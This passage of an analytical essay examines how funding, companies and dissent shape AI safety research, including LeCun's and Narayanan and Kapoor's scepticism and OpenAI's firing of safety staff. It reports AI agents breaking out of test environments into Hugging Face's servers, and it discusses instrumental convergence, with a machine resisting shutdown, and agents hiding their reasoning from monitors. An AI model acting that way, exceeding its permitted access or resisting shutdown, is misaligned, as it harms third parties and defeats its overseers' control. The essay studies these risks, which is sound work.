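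This is not conclusive, because someone who fears a loss of control may reasonably study interpretability, and much work on scheming appears on forums and company websites rather than at conferences. Some of the growth also comes from the definition. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2024 would count as having moved into AI safety, perhaps without worrying about anything new. Still, the preprint counts in *A genealogy of AI safety* support the same conclusion. The number of papers on human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, grew about sixfold in 2023, while the number of safety papers as a whole roughly doubled. The field probably grew more because language models gave researchers something to experiment on than because of the warnings.

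### How companies influence what academics study

If new models set the topics, the companies that build them influence academic research, whether or not they seek to. Companies also do much of the safety research themselves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability were the subject of 255 of the companies' 1,272 papers (20 percent) and 438 of the universities' 3,140 (14 percent). The companies concentrated on alignment and testing models, and did little work on policy or what happens after a model's release.

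Silva and Oduro think companies also steer academics through their safety frameworks, which state the dangers that would make a lab restrict a model. Most of these frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no threshold for racial discrimination (Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions). Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks determine which evaluations people build, and that this affects what researchers can get funded and published.

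Their own counts fit that argument poorly. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 11 were mainly about evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the tests these frameworks call for, and one was mainly about biological risk. Academics seem to have studied the problems they could with the models available to them, and largely ignored the dangers at the centre of the companies' frameworks.

Companies can make some experiments cheaper than others. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its own model-training service and suggested directions for safety research on models that anyone can download. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) calls the list "non-exhaustive on purpose". A grant like this leaves researchers free to reach any conclusion, including one that embarrasses the company, but it favors questions they can answer by training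 a model.

Most safety research already addresses such questions. About 94 percent of the safety papers rely on automated measurements, while about 1 percent study people and 0.8 percent use evidence from systems in real use. AI ethics researchers study people about ten times as often and real systems six times as often, even though companies control much of the information both groups need about how people use their products. This limited access might help explain the low figures in safety research, but habits and training must account for part of the difference between the fields.

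### Whether concentrated funding narrowed the field

Critics believe a few donors have bought a particular view of AI. Fortune (2025) describes research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a small circle around effective altruism, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. David Sacks cited the research as evidence that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. Tracing the money shows who paid for the research and campaigning, but not whether that work persuaded anyone.

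Dan Braun, a safety researcher, complained in May 2026 that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition" (*Dan Braun's Shortform*). A funder can narrow a field by saying what research it wants. When Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months for technical research, it drew up a list of research areas with its advisers, though it welcomed people new to those subjects (*A Call for AI Safety Research*).

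Relying on one funder is especially risky for unusual ideas. Suppose any given funder has a 30 percent chance of supporting a good but odd proposal. If three funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. AI safety funders are not fully independent, because they hire from one another and consult the same experts, so the benefit of a second or third funder is smaller than this. Coefficient's short approval process may help a little, since fewer people have to be convinced to fund an odd idea.

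Even so, the largest funder has not been able to dictate what the field studies. Coefficient praises Redwood for pioneering work on control and has committed large sums to it, yet control was the main topic of only two of the conference papers that Silva and Oduro counted, compared with 35 percent for interpretability. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, replied to Braun that detailed interpretability research had probably been bad for AI safety because it took people away from better work. He also thought that ambition had made the research itself worse. Shlegeris might see good judgement in what Braun regards as timidity, and a count of topics can't settle which of them is right.

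The opposite view is that concentrated money kept a neglected subject alive until others joined. When Smith asked whether groups like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, Berger answered that they "clearly would not". He runs the foundation that funded them, so he is not neutral, but the early numbers support his claim. Safety made up 0.5 percent of conference papers in 2020, and few other donors were interested. At times the field lacked grantmakers and projects rather than money. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with a critic that a shortage of grantmakers had held back funding. He added that the organisation had looked for opportunities it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

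Concentrated funding probably did more good than harm when the usual alternative was no funding. That defence is weaker now that conferences accept more than a thousand safety papers a year, because a dominant funder's preferences can draw researchers away from other safety questions as well as from other subjects. Silva and Oduro say that researchers have neglected how safety measures affect Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers in their study mentions Black communities in its title or abstract, partly because their definitions assign most research on social bias to ethics. But studies have found that filters meant to remove toxic language harm speakers of African American English, and the researchers presented even those findings as ethics rather than safety. Donors probably did not cause this division, since it also appears in company and university research that they never funded.

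Coefficient could find out how much its decisions matter by repeating the Dutch study on its own applicants, comparing those it barely accepted with those it barely rejected. If the rejected researchers found other money and kept working on the same questions, its influence would be smaller than its share of the funding suggests. If they gave up or switched to topics on its lists, the critics would have a strong case. To make this comparison, Coefficient would need to score every proposal before deciding. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers in AI safety currently rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and how similar grants turned out.

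## What happens to work that disagrees with the leading voices

Whether a researcher counts as a dissenter on AI risk depends on when and where they speak. Warning of extinction at a machine learning conference in 2016 meant contradicting many of the field's leaders, but at an AI safety workshop today, nearly everyone would disagree with a researcher who called the danger negligible.

### When concern was the dissenting view

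In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The next year Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in MIT Technology Review that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. He had asked 193 Fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence to arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5 percent thought it was more than 25 years away and 25 percent thought it would never come. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

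In that year's AI Impacts survey, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent, so public dismissals may have made the field look more united than it was. Dan Hendrycks suggested the same in 2023, when he called the one-sentence statement on extinction a "coming out" for some industry leaders. He said that many people in AI would express such concerns privately, according to PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Hendrycks had an interest in saying this because he organised the statement, but the survey supports his claim.

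Conferences published little safety research in those years. It made up 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 by Silva and Oduro's counts, though perhaps few people submitted any. NeurIPS did accept a 2016 paper from Russell's group on machines that learn what a person wants by interacting with that person, and the 2017 paper on training from human feedback. A reviewer could admire either paper without believing that AI might cause extinction. ICLR's published reviews could show whether reviewers before 2023 objected to the methods of safety papers or to the idea that advanced AI is dangerous.

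By September 2026, sceptics of AI risk were on the defensive in some places. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) called them "deniers", a word that recalls climate change denial. Michael I. Jordan told Cerf that society sometimes needs to talk about far-fetched things, but that such talk is "very, very harmful" once it becomes the dominant discourse. But *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported that the US president, the Chinese authorities and the head of Nvidia also dismissed the lab leaders' fears that month.

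### LeCun's case against alarm

Yann LeCun has argued for years that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In Scientific American in 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave people and other social animals a drive for power because it helped them survive and reproduce. They concluded that machines, which have no such history, would seek power only if someone built them to.

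Russell's answer is instrumental convergence. He argues that a machine told only to fetch coffee would resist being switched off, because then it couldn't fetch the coffee. LeCun replied that engineers would have to be extraordinarily foolish to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards.

He applied the same reasoning to the break-in at Hugging Face, telling Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and the test environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed", and he called the incidents "totally preventable".

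In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun argued more broadly that no machine will suddenly appear with the power to rule humanity, because AI improves gradually and in many areas at once (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, on the Korean news site iNews24). He said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. He also thinks that today's systems mostly reproduce knowledge people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software.

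Those exceptions are large, because an AI would need to write software to attack computers or improve other AI systems. The comparison with aircraft is stronger. Flying became safe because investigators learned from each crash. If AI improves gradually, engineers should be able to learn from small failures in the same way, but this defence fails if an early failure is too big to recover from.

Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI could cause harm without anyone intending it. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he says an AI will mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give it, but may adopt subgoals that lead it to want people gone. LeCun's account of July is compatible with this. Agents that did what they were asked, but broke into another company's servers along the way, are a small example of what Hinton fears.

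The two men therefore disagree mainly about whether engineers will contain such agents reliably. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 risky tests a year and its containment works in 99.9 percent of them. The chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent, even though each escape was preventable. However, an escape is not necessarily a catastrophe, and LeCun can reasonably expect the lab to improve its containment after the first one.

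LeCun also explains the alarm by attacking the people who raise it. He calls effective altruism "super toxic" and Dario Amodei "completely deluded". Yudkowsky and Soares are dismissive in return. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book, they complain that some eminent scientists wave aside the worries "without articulating much in the way of counterargument", which is unfair to LeCun.

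Yudkowsky and Soares make a better point in their supplement, about the disagreement itself. Nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that nuclear war could be catastrophic, whereas the three laureates of deep learning disagree about the danger of their own invention. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that the field is immature, and compare AI companies to physicists who grow ever larger bombs while still arguing about how the bombs work. That is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that the danger is as great as they believe, because people in an immature field can overestimate a risk as easily as underestimate it.

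### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will transform society but expect it to do so slowly. They set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything over decades while people stayed in charge.

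Their argument divides the spread of a new technology into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and organisations and laws then change to make full use of them. Each stage limits how fast the technology can spread, and a more capable model removes few of the limits in the later stages. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

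*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that society has many chances to intervene because AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They say this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because the limits on its power lie mostly outside the machine. They therefore want governments to build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harms nobody predicted. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

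Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, wrote a reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. His reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of their theses, including that AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control it safely without solving alignment.

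Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They think skilled forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict. Alexander answered that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to expect them to have reached that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on tools and training more than on biology.

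The break-in at Hugging Face was harder to reconcile with Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI as a normal technology, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, before they were deployed. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), the two admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity.

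They argue that the incidents support another of their claims, that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it can do serious harm. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. But many safety researchers expect more capable agents to hide their reasoning better, so one clumsy break-in doesn't establish whether a more skilful one would also be discovered in time.

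Kapoor and Narayanan now agree with the safety community that new rules and technical work are urgent, though they would fund more work on controlling agents before more work on aligning them. Their position is very different from LeCun's lack of concern. Treating all sceptics as one camp would hide that some want much of what Hinton wants.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay drew attention even though it disagreed with the most famous voices. They call it "the most influential thing either of us had ever done". Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend work they admire, praised its title as a particularly important contribution. The essay may also be less of a dissent than it seems, since O'Donovan and colleagues concluded from their survey that most AI researchers already see AI as a fairly normal technology.

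### Whether distant risks distract from present harm

Many researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as bias and lack of accountability, object more to the focus on extinction than to any estimate of its probability. They argue that attention and money are limited, and that legislators who spend time on superintelligence have less for people whom algorithms have already wronged. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute made this case against the 2023 statement, telling PopSci that talk of hypothetical risks draws attention from "the concrete harms of AI today", including exploited labour and stolen data.

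The objection holds even if extinction is possible. If most of the people who decide what to study and regulate are treated well by today's systems, they may keep postponing justice for everyone else until they have dealt with a danger that never arrives. Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. Few people on either side would disagree, but his answer leaves open how to divide a fixed budget.

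Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the objection in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both at once, but we can infer little from it about funders and legislators, who have to choose between projects.

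In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) suspects that predictions of apocalypse help AI companies raise money while avoiding responsibility for what they have already done. But she welcomes the fact that the September warnings got more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation. Alarm about extinction could help the cause that Baker thinks it harms, if it brings legislators to the subject and they pass laws that also deal with bias and labour.

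### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured this divide in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

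They labelled each paper by the terms it contained. Of these, 2,874 had only safety terms, 2,959 had only ethics terms, and 609 had both. They scored each author by adding up these terms across all their papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking co-authors.

In this network, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 percent. These percentages imply that out of every 1,000 collaborations, about 469 were within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between the two. If people had chosen partners without regard to camp, about half of all collaborations would still have been within the same camp.

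Part of the gap between 83 percent and 50 percent comes from how the study labels authors. Two authors who have only written with each other have the same papers, so they automatically get the same label. Someone with only safety papers can never have written with someone who has only ethics papers, because their joint paper would count for both of them. The 169 collaborations across the divide must therefore involve authors with mixed records, who were somehow assigned to one side or the other. These mixed authors make up 51 percent of the network, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of two isolated communities. A fairer method would label each author by the papers they wrote without the collaborator in question.

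Roytburg and Miller also used shortest paths to study who connects the camps. A path is a chain of people in which each has coauthored with the next, and the shortest path between two people has the fewest steps. Suppose Ana and Bo work mainly on safety, and Dev and Eve mainly on ethics. Carla has coauthored with all four, and Bo has also coauthored with Eve. Bo reaches Eve in one step, but the shortest paths for the other three pairs across the camps go through Carla, so she is on three of the four, or 75 percent. Without her, only Bo and Eve would still be connected.

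In the real network, the 1 percent of authors with the most collaborators, about 46 people, were on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors to see how much the links between the two fields depended on them, and repeated the test with the safety and ethics labels shuffled at random for comparison.

| Authors removed | Paths through top 1% | With shuffled labels | Paths through top 5% | With shuffled labels |
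|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 84.9% | 82.5% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the exchange between the camps is extremely fragile, because the share of the top 1 percent falls to zero once 100 authors are removed. But the top 1 percent contains fewer than 50 people, so the zero probably means only that the study had removed the people it was counting. The shuffled labels give nearly the same figures throughout, so most of the concentration comes from the general pattern of scientific collaboration, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, and little of it is specific to safety and ethics.

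Their clearest evidence of a divide is that a path of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 percent of author pairs from different camps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. Within safety, 23.6 percent of pairs were that close. Within ethics, only 15 percent were, so ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

The co-authorship network doesn't measure whether people in one camp read or believe the other. A safety researcher may read the work on algorithmic bias and agree with most of it without ever needing a co-author who works on it. People who disagree can also write together. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were preparing a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team on what they had in common, which would link them in a network like this one without bringing their forecasts any closer. The study also leaves out preprints and forum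 posts, where much of the alignment community argues with its critics.

### Whether a famous dissenter helps the others

A researcher who doubts the danger can cite LeCun, just as worried researchers before 2023 could cite Russell. Experiments on conformity suggest that having such an ally makes people more willing to disagree with a group. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one actor gave the right answer.

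The ally in Asch's experiments had no special standing, so a well-known colleague might be no better than an unknown one at freeing other people to speak. Asch's participants could also see the correct answer for themselves, but a junior researcher who is unsure about AI risk may just switch from deferring to Hinton to deferring to LeCun.

Support from eminent people doesn't remove the risks of speaking out. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about their employers. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it, but six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all the signatories who worked at OpenAI at the time.

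An experiment could test whether LeCun's view of AI risk persuades other researchers or only encourages those who already share it to say so. The organisers would show his view to a random half of a group of researchers, then have some in each half answer questions about AI risk anonymously and the others under their own names. If reading his view changed only the signed answers, it would have made doubters more willing to speak openly. If it changed the anonymous answers too, it would have changed what people thought.

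Citations could show how dissenting papers fare, but neither Silva and Oduro's counts nor the network study includes citation data. Roytburg and Miller left out citations because these are a noisy sign of how readers receive a paper. A fair comparison would match papers that call catastrophe likely with papers that call it unlikely, by year, topic and the authors' earlier record, as Weissburg and colleagues did for papers shared on social media. Researchers would also have to read the citing passages, since a paper can be cited hundreds of times by people who think it is wrong.

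"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, criticised the race to build ever larger language models and has thousands of citations. Google had asked Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw the paper or remove her name, and she lost her job in the dispute that followed. Google said she had resigned, while she said it had fired her. The dispute made the paper famous, so its success is poor evidence of how less publicised criticism is received.

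### Dissent inside the companies

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it had fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which carried the Associated Press report, quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but the company did not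 disclose the specific reasons.

The three gave their own account on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Each described a different dispute:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. The letter adds that the company was still writing its rules for such an investigation while it was under way.
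- Wang said the reason she received was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She clicked on a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which means that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes down. He said that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed.

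They also denied having leaked information to the press about a less monitorable kind of model.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The letter is detailed but comes from people defending their reputations, while OpenAI has given too little detail for anyone to check its account. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about documents while doing valuable safety work. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests, but Wang's dispute over email access doesn't obviously fit that explanation.

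The dismissals could silence other employees whichever side is right. Korbak and colleagues write that people who don't know what the three did wrong must guess "where the line is", and the safest choice is to avoid outside evaluators. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing anyone's case by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with evaluators, which is one of the letter's requests.

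The three did not disagree with OpenAI's leaders about whether AI is dangerous. In their letter, they quote chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's warning that monitorability is "fragile" and ask Sam Altman to keep his September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. By the letter's count, nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so concern about the danger was common there. Inside a frontier lab, it may be riskier to dissent about what outsiders are allowed to know than about whether AI is dangerous.

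Companies have several ways to discourage criticism from current and former employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. Jacob Coxon still owned OpenAI shares when he accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Under the old terms, he might have had to choose between keeping his shares and criticising the company.

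California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

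The law would probably not settle a case like Korbak's. It does not include private evaluators such as METR among those to whom employees may report, and Korbak says he was doing his job, not whistleblowing. The law also covers only dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. It does not protect an employee who thinks the company is exaggerating the risk or neglecting the smaller harms that AI ethics researchers study.
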